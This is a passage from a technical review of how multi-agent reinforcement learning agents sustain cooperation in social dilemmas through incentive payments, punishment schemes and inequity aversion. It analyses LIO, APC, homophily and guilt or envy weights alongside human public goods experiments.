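They also tested the apple-gatherer's incentive function at intervals against three scripted partners: one that cleaned waste, one that fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one that only moved around in the river. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the function rewarded successful cleaning clearly more than misses. After episode 40,000, it rewarded misses as well, probably because the real partner almost always cleaned successfully by then and misses had become rare in training. This doesn't explain the earlier lapse, which happened while the function still distinguished cleaning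 from misses.

Yang and colleagues conclude that payments can stay correct if agents keep exploring enough. By the end of training, at least 10% of actions in the two-agent Escape Room were random, and 30% in the three-agent version, compared with 5% in Cleanup. Escape Room payments remained well targeted. But random actions reduce reward, so agents must give up some of it to keep paying for the right behaviour.

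### Why success may weaken payments

The forgetting in Cleanup may be part of a more general problem, which the running example illustrates. What follows is an inference from LIO's equations, not a result that Yang and colleagues report.

With a softmax, raising the payment for cooperation by a small amount δ increases the partner's probability of cooperating by 2αq²(1 − q)²δ at its next update. The giver gains 2 for each unit of that increase. It also pays the extra δ whenever the partner cooperates, a fraction q of the time, and weights this cost by w. Raising the payment is therefore worthwhile only if

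4αq(1 − q)² > w.

| Partner's probability of cooperating | Cost weight above which payments shrink |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039α |
| 50% | 0.5α |
| 90% | 0.036α |
| 99% | 0.0004α |

A partner that almost never cooperates learns little from the payment because it seldom receives it. If the partner already cooperates almost every round, the giver pays almost every round too, but the payment can hardly increase cooperation any further. The giver's incentive to pay is more than a thousand times weaker when the partner cooperates 99% of the time than when it cooperates 50% of the time.

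Cooperation doesn't have to collapse. With a cost weight of 0.036α, payments shrink once the partner cooperates more than 90% of the time. When payments fall below 1, cooperation starts to decline, slowly at first, and when it drops below 90%, payments grow again. In this simplified model, payments and cooperation keep cycling around a payment of 1 and a cooperation rate of 90%. But if a swing takes cooperation below about 1%, payments also shrink at that level and don't recover. In the same way, a large cost weight at the start of training can prevent cooperation from developing.

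The giver stops paying because it looks only one update ahead. If it accounted for everything its partner would eventually learn, stopping would save it 1.1 but lose it cooperation worth 2. LIO instead compares the saving with only the small amount of cooperation lost at the next update.

The 2020 results partly fit this account. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues found that agents at the lever still received payments late in training. But in the version with a single possible giver, the recipient's average reward was below zero. They explain that payments didn't have to stay above 1 throughout, because a recipient already inclined to pull the lever might not go back to standing still. In a sample run of the ordinary two-agent game, the giver sometimes paid nothing, which is the weakening the inequality predicts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to LIO's ability to detect when a payment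 is unnecessary.

In Cleanup, gatherers were still rewarding cleaners at the end. But we would expect that anyway with a cost weight of only 0.0001, so the result doesn't show what would happen if givers bore the full cost. The Prisoner's Dilemma runs can't test the prediction at all, because with a cost weight of zero the giver never has a reason to stop.

### What happened when others ran LIO

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran LIO with its original settings in a two-agent Escape Room where the reward for leaving was 1.1 instead of 10. One agent kept pulling the lever after its partner had stopped paying, and its return fell below 0. Independent learners got 0 in this version by staying where they were. The low reward makes this a hard test, because an agent that fully compensates its partner for pulling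 the lever keeps at most 0.1.

Cleanup failed in the opposite way. After payments, the cleaner's return was about 100 and the apple gatherer's was about −60, whereas independent learners got about 5 each. Payments cancel out in the pair's total, so the two gathered only about 40 apples, and the gatherer must have paid at least 60 more than it received. When the gatherer reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning, and the agents' behavior kept swinging back and forth.

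The tiny cost weight probably explains much of this overpayment. A payment of 60 counts as only 0.006 in the objective that trains the incentive function, and not at all in the reward that trains the policy. The group does better than without payments, but the agent that pays would be better off not taking part. Yang and colleagues measure group performance with returns that leave out payments, so their measure can't show this loss.

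Chelărescu also let agents refuse payments, hoping that givers would learn to offer enough. This greatly reduced exploitation in the modified Escape Room, but the agents also stopped cooperating.

Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, varied the set-up in Cleanup and found that LIO was sensitive to random starting positions and to what the designer builds into the incentive function. In the original LIO study, that function received a direct signal of which agents had fired the cleaning beam. Guresti et al. also froze trained incentive functions and made the agents explore afresh, and the frozen functions did not reliably keep the system stable. A trained LIO function thus seems to depend on continuing to adjust to a particular partner, and may not contain a general rule for rewarding cooperation.

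### Moving the payments to a planner

Much of the later work avoids the problem of selfish givers by having a central planner make the payments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed the Incentive Designer, a central counterpart to LIO, in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. The planner in IQ-Flow (2023) needs no access to agents' parameters or learning rules. It uses stored experience to estimate which action in each situation is best for the group and which is best for the agent, then adjusts payments until the two match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means making cooperation more rewarding than defection, whether the other player cooperates or defects.

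In an Escape Room with ten agents and five needed at the lever, IQ-Flow reached the best possible return of 45. Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the Incentive Designer, which did about as badly in their tests as no payments. In good runs on the small Cleanup map, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on the group's total. But its results varied a lot late in training, when the agents' policies had drifted away from what the planner had learned. To get stable results, Guresti and colleagues reset the agents every 1,000 episodes. Here too, payments worked better when something kept returning the agents to less settled behaviour.

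However, IQ-Flow's payments still worked when frozen after training, and new agents learned faster with them than with a shared reward. The contrast with LIO's frozen functions makes sense because LIO optimizes payments to improve a given partner's next update, while IQ-Flow optimizes them to make cooperation the better choice for any self-interested agent. Only the second aim still applies after training stops, although no study has compared the two methods' frozen payments under identical conditions.

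*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) addresses both cost and foresight. A leader chooses payments to maximize its own return minus a weighted cost, given that every follower responds with its best policy. Wei, Han and Fu prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and test it in a grid world.

In the running example, this approach removes the reason for payments to fade. Any payment below 1 leads to defection, so the leader gains nothing by cutting a payment that is just enough. But Wei and colleagues assume that a follower with two equally good options picks the one the leader prefers. The leader would therefore pay exactly 1, which gives a partner that learns by gradient no incentive to cooperate. The followers in their study also don't affect one another's situations, so it doesn't show that the method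 can resolve a dilemma among followers.

In two other methods, the planner minimizes a social cost that doesn't include what it pays out, so it has no reason to stop paying. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) adjusts incentives without differentiating through the agents' responses or knowing their private costs. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends planning to games that unfold over time, with taxes and subsidies that depend on the shared state and each agent's action. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) instead infers reward functions from examples of group behaviour, ranked by how well the group withstood disruptions. The inferred rewards reduced the number of collapses, but the method assumes that agents see the full state and that the timing of disruptions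 is known.

### Influence without a central planner

Some recent methods let agents influence one another without giving each other rewards. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn how to rate their neighbours, and the rating an agent receives scales part of its own environment reward. Giving a good rating doesn't reduce the rater's reward, so there is no penalty that would train agents to stop giving them. The scheme does require agents to accept that their neighbours' ratings change the value of their own rewards.

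*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that works through ordinary moves. An agent's advantage is how much better an action does than the agent's usual return. The method adds a term that multiplies the agent's own past advantages by the other agents' current ones. An agent that has done better than expected so far becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the others, and one that has done worse becomes less likely to. The formula fits into PPO and works with more than two agents and with partial observation. Unlike LIO, it doesn't need to calculate how each recipient will update.

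In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), an agent that chooses to help another bears the full loss in payoff itself. Agents also pass on gossip that affects reputations. Each agent calculates how an action will change its reputation with its peers, how they will pass that on, and how much help it will eventually receive in return. Its objective includes both the payoff it gives up and the help it receives, with no added reward for cooperating. An agent therefore has a reason to keep helping even if the recipient's behaviour no longer changes, because stopping would damage its reputation with everyone who might help it later.

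## Why does rewarding or punishing others create a second free-rider problem?

With two agents, the one that rewards cooperation also gets the whole benefit of it. In the running example, a giver that transfers 1.1 to its partner for cooperating gains 2 and keeps 0.9. Suppose a third agent also gains 2 whenever that partner cooperates. The giver is still better off than if nobody rewarded the partner, but the third agent keeps the full 2, so the giver and the third agent each prefer that the other give the reward. If they share a single gain of 2, each gets only 1, and an agent that transfers 1.1 on its own loses 0.1.

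Rewarding or punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff. An agent that cooperates but leaves the rewarding and punishing to others is a second-order free-rider. Because it cooperates in the game itself, a scheme aimed at defectors never affects it.

### Sanctions as a public good

Before research on learning agents took up this argument, Oliver (1980) applied it to strikes, fund-raising campaigns and protest movements in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that self-interested people join such efforts only if they are separately rewarded for joining or penalized for staying out. Oliver objected that Olson never asked why anyone would supply those incentives. Everyone in the group benefits from the cooperation an incentive brings about, whether or not they helped supply the incentive, so supplying one "provides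 a public good" on which people can also free-ride.

In Oliver's model, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1 give a person the same incentive to cooperate, but they are very different for whoever supplies them. Rewards go to those who cooperate, so the supplier normally has to provide more as the scheme succeeds, whereas there are no penalties to impose once everyone cooperates. Oliver concluded that rewards suit efforts that need a few participants and penalties suit those that need everyone, although the use of penalties is often "uneven and cyclical". Groups can also add another layer of incentives, as when a charity campaign gives business leaders lunches and public thanks for pressing their employees to donate, but someone then has to pay for the lunches.

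Sanctioning can still be rational. An agent may give up much less to sanction others than it gains from the cooperation that follows, as the giver that keeps 0.9 does. Oliver also pointed out that people may find it worthwhile to supply incentives even when they would not find it worthwhile to cooperate.

The problem also arises in evolutionary theory, where strategies with higher payoffs spread. According to *When Punishment Pays*, contributors who do not punish should in theory displace those who do, after which punishment becomes unstable and cooperation declines. Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, objects that models which avoid this outcome usually rely on another mechanism already known to favour cooperation. In Salahshour's own model, a second game about punishment follows the public goods game, and costly punishment evolves without any such mechanism.

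### People punish anyway

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In every round, each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a project that paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens per token contributed. A contributed token therefore cost its owner 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6. In half of the rounds, members could then see what the others had given and pay to assign them punishment points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30.

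Average contributions in the last of ten rounds were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group in every round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group in every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Purely selfish players would never punish here. In the changing groups, a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same free-rider again, so if the free-rider behaved better afterwards, strangers would benefit. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. An independent learner has no such motive unless a designer adds one. Envy, for example, can make it worthwhile for the learner to fine an agent that earns more.

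People who free-ride on contributions do not necessarily free-ride on punishment. In a one-shot game in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018), free-riders punished just as much as cooperators, according to the review *Punishment*. These results contradict many models' assumption that only contributors punish.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because both the punisher and the target lose money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 360 versions of the game, played by 7,100 people, that varied 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and the cost of punishing. In the first and broader wave, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But it lowered groups' earnings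 from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss depending on the setting, and the best predictor of the effect was whether group members could talk to each other. A follow-up with 20 new pairs of conditions found a smaller average loss and a similar spread.

### Ten agents and four strategies

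*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, a 2021 study by Dong, Wang and colleagues, gives the closest analysis of the problem for learning agents. Ten policy-gradient agents play a one-step game in which each can contribute to a common pot, defect or abstain. Contributing costs 1 and adds 3 to the pot, which contributors and defectors share equally. Abstainers get 1 instead of a share. A fourth option, punishing, means contributing and also paying to fine defectors.

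In the table, s is the fraction of participants that put something into the pot. The shares of punishers and defectors are fractions of all ten agents.

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contribute | 3s − 1 |
| Defect | 3s − 2 × share of punishers |
| Abstain | 1 |
| Punish | 3s − 1 − 0.35 × share of defectors |

Without punishers, the population cycles from abstaining to contributing to defecting and back. When everyone else abstains, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 3 and earns 2, twice as much as an abstainer. Others then join, and the return on each contribution is split among more agents. With more than three participants, an agent gets back less than 1 from its own contribution. With all ten, it gets back 0.3, so defecting earns 0.7 more than contributing, and defectors multiply. Once fewer than two thirds of participants contribute, contributing earns less than abstaining, and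 below one third, defecting does too. Agents then withdraw until so few take part that contributing is worthwhile again.

Every training run that Dong and colleagues plot for this game circled this way, near universal abstention. Agents in the running example cannot abstain, so they stay at mutual defection.

Punishers make defecting less attractive, but they are at a disadvantage against ordinary contributors. Both pay 1 and both get the same share of the pot. The only difference is the cost of fining, so a switch from contributing to punishing changes an agent's payoff by

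−(k/n) × (expected number of defectors among the others),

where k = 0.35 is the cost of punishing and n = 10 is the number of agents. The study's main text gives this as −k times the expected number of defectors. Its appendix adds the division by n, which matches the payoffs in the table. With three defectors, a punisher earns 0.105 less than a contributor, and there is no number of defectors with which it earns more.

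If nobody defects, contributors and punishers all earn 2, so the agents' gradients no longer favour one over the other and nothing keeps agents punishing. Defecting gains an agent 0.7, and each punisher lowers a defector's payoff by 0.2. With all ten agents taking part, it therefore takes four punishers among the other nine to outweigh the gain. Suppose six agents punish and four only contribute. If two punishers happen to become contributors, nobody's payoff changes, but each of the four remaining punishers now faces only three others and would gain 0.1 by defecting.

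*Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, a study of human groups of ten, used a similar condition, in which no single participant's punishment was severe enough to deter a free-rider. In earlier pilot groups of five, people rarely punished because most groups contained no defector.

### The lost safe region

Dong and colleagues also calculated where the exact gradients lead from every possible mix of strategies. They call the mixes that lead to cooperation the "safe region" (the basin of attraction of cooperation). When contributors could exploit punishers, there was no safe region, and some populations kept circling among uncooperative mixes without settling. Changing the main parameters by 20%, one at a time, did not produce a safe region.

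The published payoffs suggest an exception, though. If every agent starts by punishing 90% of the time and defecting 10%, the study's update rule eliminates defection first and leaves the agents punishing about 95% of the time. Everyone then contributes, and no gradient moves the agents away from that state. Dong and colleagues may not have counted it as cooperative because nothing keeps the share of punishers fixed. Real learners also keep trying random actions, which brings back occasional defectors and makes punishing a disadvantage again. The payoffs therefore better support the claim that this cooperation is fragile than the claim that it can never occur.

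The test with 20% changes also keeps the option to abstain. In the related 2022 simulations of *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, that option hindered the evolution of cooperation in small groups and helped it in large groups, but only for a limited range of payoffs to abstainers.

So far, the agents have ignored their influence on one another's learning. An appendix to the 2021 study analyzes an agent that looks one update ahead, as a LIO agent does, in a version without abstainers where punishing is a separate decision. If β is the step size, deciding to punish raises the probability that each of the nine other agents contributes by 0.2β. The punisher gets 0.3 from each extra contribution, so it gains 9 × 0.2β × 0.3 = 0.54β, ignoring some smaller terms. With a step size of 0.01, the gain is 0.0054, while punishing reduces the punisher's reward by 0.035 for each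 expected defector. The other agents receive the same share of the extra contributions without bearing that loss. Dong and colleagues conclude that whether punishing brings a net gain or a net loss depends on the step size, and they could not solve the case in which every agent looks ahead.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is to fine contributors who fail to punish. Dong and colleagues tested a version in which these contributors pay the same fine as defectors, and a punisher bears the same cost for each agent it fines. When all ten agents take part, punishing earns more than only contributing once two of the other nine punish, and more than defecting once five do.

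A safe region therefore exists, but the population may not reach it. One of three simulated runs reached stable cooperation, and the other two fell back into the cycle of contributing, defecting and abstaining.

The remedy also works partly because the game requires any agent that punishes defectors to punish non-punishers as well. Agents cannot choose to punish only defectors, which would reduce their own payoffs less. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes the regress that could otherwise follow, in which agents that do not punish second-order free-riders are third-order free-riders and would need punishing too. The paper notes that a fund to which everyone contributes before the game can limit this regress, because it shows who has not contributed even when nobody defects.

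Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested individual and pool punishment in groups of five people. Players could contribute €0.50 to a pot that was multiplied by 3.1, keep the money, or abstain and receive a guaranteed €0.40. In some groups, players decided whether to punish individually after seeing the contributions. In others, they decided beforehand whether to pay €0.50 towards a "police" that fined defectors. From round 11 of 25 onwards, contributors who did not support punishment had to pay the same fine as defectors.

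With individual punishment, the new fine made no significant difference to cooperation or payoffs, because there were few defectors and players rarely had to decide whether to punish. With the police fund, few players had paid before the change, but afterwards a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds. Defection fell, but average payoffs also fell by about a third, because players had to keep paying for a police force that had almost no one to punish. The group would have earned more without the fund, but anyone who stopped paying could be fined.

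### Making similar agents sanction alike

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is homophily, which pushes agents that behave alike in the game to sanction alike. In the one-step game, contributors and punishers behave alike because both contribute. Each agent therefore shifts towards whichever of the two is more common among the others. This adds

2λ × min(probability of contributing, probability of punishing)

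to the advantage of punishing over contributing if the others punish more than they merely contribute, and subtracts it if they punish less. The strength of the push, λ, is 0.2.

Suppose every agent punishes 80% of the time, contributes without punishing 10% of the time and defects 10% of the time. Punishing then has a disadvantage of 0.0315 against contributing without punishing, but homophily adds 0.04 in its favour. This restores a safe region, which is larger than the one produced by fines for non-punishers and remained under the 20% changes to the parameters.

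However, even with a stronger push, the safe region never covered more than about 40% of all possible mixes, so most starting points still led to failure. Homophily also did not remove the endless cycles. It makes agents follow the majority, which helps only if the majority already punishes. If contributors outnumber punishers, homophily even speeds up the loss of the punishers.

For Cleanup and Harvest, Dong and colleagues trained each agent to choose its moves and, separately, whether to reward, fine or ignore each of the others. An agent that rewards or fines another loses a tenth of the amount the other gains or loses. An algorithm groups agents by what they did in the last ten steps, such as how much they cleaned or harvested, and an extra training term pushes each agent to reward and fine as others in its group do.

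Over five runs per setting, agents with homophily learned to cooperate stably within about 5 million steps, both in Harvest and in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents. LIO learned three-agent Cleanup within 2 million steps but did worse with more agents. When Dong and colleagues removed only the homophily term, returns dropped, most of all in the larger groups. In Cleanup with five and ten agents, returns fell below those of every rival method, including ordinary selfish learners.

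After about 2 million steps of learning in the study's five-agent Cleanup game, some agents began to reward those that cleaned, while others ate the extra apples and gave no rewards. Returns rose and fell until about 3.3 million steps. From 3.9 million steps on, three agents harvested and rewarded the two that cleaned, and no second-order free-riders remained.

This description is better evidence of second-order free-riding than the oscillation, because Chelărescu also saw behaviour oscillate in Cleanup with only two agents, where there was no third agent to leave the rewarding to. The comparison without the homophily term shows that the term matters, though only where sanctioning deducts little from an agent's own reward. Dong and colleagues chose a deduction of a tenth because larger deductions discouraged agents from sanctioning and smaller ones led them to sanction too much.

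A nearly stripped patch could also recover much faster in their Harvest than in the version by Hughes and colleagues, because a cell with one apple nearby regrew its own with a probability of 5% per step instead of 0.5%.

### Paying the punishers

A designer can also make punishment profitable. Dasgupta and Musolesi trained groups of five DQN agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with one network for choosing moves and another for deciding whether to punish. Punishing subtracts 10 from the punisher's reward and 3 from the target's. Under one scheme, an agent that punishes a defector gets 12 back, for a net gain of 2, which removes the second-order dilemma.

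Under the other scheme it gets only 7 back and loses 3. Reputation is meant to make up for the loss. Agents may choose their partners by reputation, which improves when an agent punishes a defector and falls when it punishes a cooperator.

Punishment between partners promoted cooperation in these experiments, and it worked better when agents could choose whom to play with. Adding punishment by outsiders produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But the most cooperative groups again did not earn the most reward, because groups in which only partners punished each other earned more.

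Paid punishers may also punish for the money. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports a one-shot game in which one person could keep $20 or split it with another, and a third could take away some of the first person's money whether or not the first had shared. Paying the third person a bonus for punishing made cooperation less stable.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found an extreme case among learning agents. One of the methods they tested, CNM, gives agents an extra reward for punishments that follow the group's consensus. In the two-agent Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action. They earned the extra reward but never learned to collect coins.

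### Punishment by a fixed rule

Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), removes the decision to punish from the agent's policy. Before learning to play, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. After this training, the network stays fixed. It gives each possible action a probability, and an action counts as defection if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible actions.

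During play, a formula sets the punishment. Its size is the probability of the punished action divided by the probability of the most harmful action, so the worst defection gets the full penalty and lesser ones get part of it. The chance of punishing starts at 1 and equals 1 minus the fraction of earlier periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection. The punisher loses reward in proportion to the penalty.

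Tang and colleagues prove that APC agents converge to cooperation in a repeated public goods game. Five agents each have 1 to contribute, and the pot triples before they share it. A contributor gets back 3/5 of what it gives, and a defector loses an amount δ, the fine, for each of the other four agents that punish it, so contributing changes an agent's payoff by

3/5 − 1 + 4δ = 4δ − 0.4.

This is positive if the fine is above 0.1. The cost of punishing does not appear, because an agent bears it whether it contributes or defects.

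In the experiments, agents cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when punishing cost as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is a weak deterrent. The adaptive rule may also contribute. If early punishments fail and the chance of punishing drops to one half, the fine must exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1, which the proof does not account for.

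The table shows the group's total environment reward in four sequential games, for APC and for two versions with a part removed.

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Chance of punishing fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

The trained network is essential. Adapting the chance of punishing hardly matters when all agents use APC, because they soon stop defecting, but it helps against opponents that defect regardless, because it keeps an agent from losing reward on useless punishment. These totals leave out the losses from fines, both to the agents fined and to those imposing the fines. In the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, such losses outweighed the benefits of punishment for people on average.

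APC does not solve the second-order problem, because its agents learn only their moves in the game and the formula determines their punishments. In the public goods experiment that used a fine of 0.7, one punisher would have been enough to outweigh the 0.4 gained by defecting. Any one agent could therefore have stopped punishing without making defection attractive to the others, and would have saved 0.7 for each full fine it no longer imposed. An agent free to choose would have had a clear incentive to stop as long as some defection remained.

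The fixed rule also explains how cooperation can survive when punishing costs several times more than the fine. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) states that punishment is likely to fail in an evolutionary model if costs exceed fines, even if every cooperator agrees to punish. In that model, strategies that do badly disappear, but an APC agent keeps punishing however far it falls behind others, unless punishment stops working.

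Tang and colleagues also tested agents that learn whom to punish, using a separate network trained to maximize the group's total environment reward. In the Coin Game, these agents never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Second-order free-riding can't explain this failure, because the punishment networks were trained to maximize the group's reward. The agents may have been unable to connect a fine with the change in behaviour that follows much later, the same difficulty agents have with gifts.

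## When does inequity aversion hold cooperation, and when does it fail?

Gifts and fines are hard to learn because their effects are delayed. Inequity aversion shortens that delay, since an agent loses reward as soon as its payoff differs from the others'. But when everyone defects equally, payoffs don't differ, so no agent is penalized.

### Thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model, as Hughes and colleagues restate it, gives player i in a group of N the utility

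U = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, and both sums run over the other players j. The first sum measures how far the player is behind the others and the second how far it is ahead of them. The weight on envy is α and the weight on guilt is β. With two players, the running example becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
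|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −3α |
| Defect | 3 − 3β | 1 |

As Altmann and colleagues point out, the payoffs have changed only in the two outcomes where one player exploits the other. The exploiter is 3 ahead and loses 3β, and its partner is 3 behind and loses 3α.

Mutual cooperation is stable if a player gains nothing by leaving it, so 2 must be at least 3 − 3β. In general terms, the guilt weight must be at least

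(T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3.

Envy doesn't affect this condition, because a player that abandons mutual cooperation moves ahead of its partner. Mutual defection is stable whatever the weights on guilt and envy. A player that switches to cooperation alone earns 0 instead of 1 and falls behind its partner, so guilt can't encourage the switch and envy discourages it further. With a guilt weight above 1/3, the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, in which learners can end at mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

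The starting point then matters. If the partner cooperates with probability q, a switch from defecting to cooperating changes a player's utility by

q(3β − 1) − (1 − q)(1 + 3α).

With guilt above 1/3, this is positive when q is greater than (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). For a guilt weight of 0.5, the thresholds are these:

| Envy weight | Partner must cooperate more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 of the time |
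| 1 | 8/9 of the time |
| 5 | about 97% of the time |

Without punishment, then, envy makes cooperation harder. It only adds to the loss of a cooperator whose partner defects, which shrinks the basin of attraction of mutual cooperation. Two memoryless agents that start out cooperating half the time learn to cooperate only if guilt exceeds envy by more than 2/3. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people usually weigh envy more heavily than guilt. Learners with such preferences that started out the same way would end in mutual defection, however strong the preferences were.

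Altmann and colleagues report that inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are each 3 lower than those used here, and that the method needs careful tuning even there. This shift doesn't change the thresholds, so the formulas also predict failure unless the weights happen to suit the starting policies.

### Guilt and envy in larger groups

An appendix by Hughes and colleagues extends the argument to many players. It uses α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of their main text. In the main text's symbols, suppose that in the short run every defector earns d and every cooperator earns a smaller amount c, because the harm from defecting comes later. If a share k of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of that share by d − c, and its utility is

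d − βk(d − c).

A cooperator is ahead of nobody, so guilt leaves its payoff at c. Cooperating is better only if βk is greater than 1, so more than 1/β of the group must already cooperate. That is more than half the group when the guilt weight β is 2, and no share is large enough when β is 1 or less.

This threshold is much higher than the 1/3 in the running example. There, a player that defects gains 1 but ends up 3 ahead of its partner, because defecting also takes 2 from the partner. In the short-run model, defecting hasn't yet hurt anyone, so the defector is ahead by no more than it gained.

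Envy works the other way round, provided that envious agents can fine others. Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mostly on defectors. One reason they give is that agents which fine others avoid provoking each other, for fear of retaliation. Another is that keeping away from such an agent may itself amount to cooperating, since in Harvest it means leaving apples alone. Envy and the fines it provokes then lower a cooperator's payoff by a(1 − k)(d − c) and a defector's by b(1 − k)(d − c), where b is larger than a. Cooperating is better as long as

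(b − a)(1 − k) > 1.

If b − a is 5, cooperation grows until 80% of the group cooperates and then stops, because there are too few defectors left to provoke many fines. So envy can start cooperation from nothing but has less effect as defectors become rare, whereas guilt can only sustain cooperation once enough agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect guilt to work in games where several agents learn to cooperate early, as in Cleanup, and envy to work where agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest.

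### What smoothing does to the weights

In games with many steps, the agents of Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of recent rewards. Agent j's total is

eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, the agent learns from its environment reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which now compare these totals. Every agent can see everyone's total.

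Smoothing rewards over time gives a small guilt weight much more effect than it would have in a single round. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 in *Fairness over Equality*. At these values, a reward loses half its influence in about six steps, and a steady gap between two agents builds up to 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 times its size. If one player keeps exploiting the other in a repeated version of the running example, its smoothed lead grows to about 27.5, compared with 3 in a single round. A guilt weight of about 0.036 is then enough to cancel its gain of 1 per round, whereas a single round requires 1/3.

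In their 2018 sweep, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5. In the one-shot game, a guilt weight of 0.05 would reduce the exploiter's payoff of 3 by only 0.15, so defection would still be the better choice. In a longer game, its effect depends on λ. The multiplier is about 2 when λ is 0.5 and about 17 when λ is 0.95, so a weight tuned for one value of λ can be far too strong or too weak for another.

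The guilt weight β can also be too high. Eating an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward but also keeps it further ahead in later steps. With Demir and colleagues' values, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses a total of 9.2β for each apple, so it loses more than it gains once β exceeds about 0.11. A guilt weight of 1/3, which makes cooperation stable in the one-shot game, would therefore stop such an agent from eating at all.

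Smoothing also penalizes some arrangements that are fair over a whole episode. If two agents swap between cleaning and eating every hundred steps, they earn the same in the end. But rewards from the previous turn fade from the smoothed totals within a few dozen steps, so the eater incurs a guilt penalty and the cleaner an envy penalty for most of the episode.

Researchers usually pick the weights by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate one from an earlier experiment with 40 people, by measuring how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered people's happiness when they had caused it. They applied the resulting weight of 1.118 to PPO agents in a two-player lottery whenever a risky choice left the partner with less than the average payout. The agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people and 39.8% for agents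 with a weight of 1. This is weak support for the method, because the human estimate could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.44), each weight had only one training run, and the lottery isn't a social dilemma. The weight also couldn't be used in a game with smoothed rewards, where it would be ten times the limit just calculated.

### The experiments of 2018

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five agents. The agents learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the game at once. Selfish A3C agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest.

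When all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose well above that of selfish agents without any need for fines. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent soon learns that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its guilt, because it makes more apples for everyone else. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine others for eating, but this doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

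However, guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues cite this need for a uniformly guilty group as evidence that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". These agents can be exploited because one that cleans while others eat earns less than they do, so its guilt is zero and the guilt term in its utility function doesn't discourage it from continuing to clean.

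In Harvest the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, because the guilt signal depends on which apples are nearby and changes too quickly for agents to learn restraint from it. Envy helped much more. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined agents that took too many apples.

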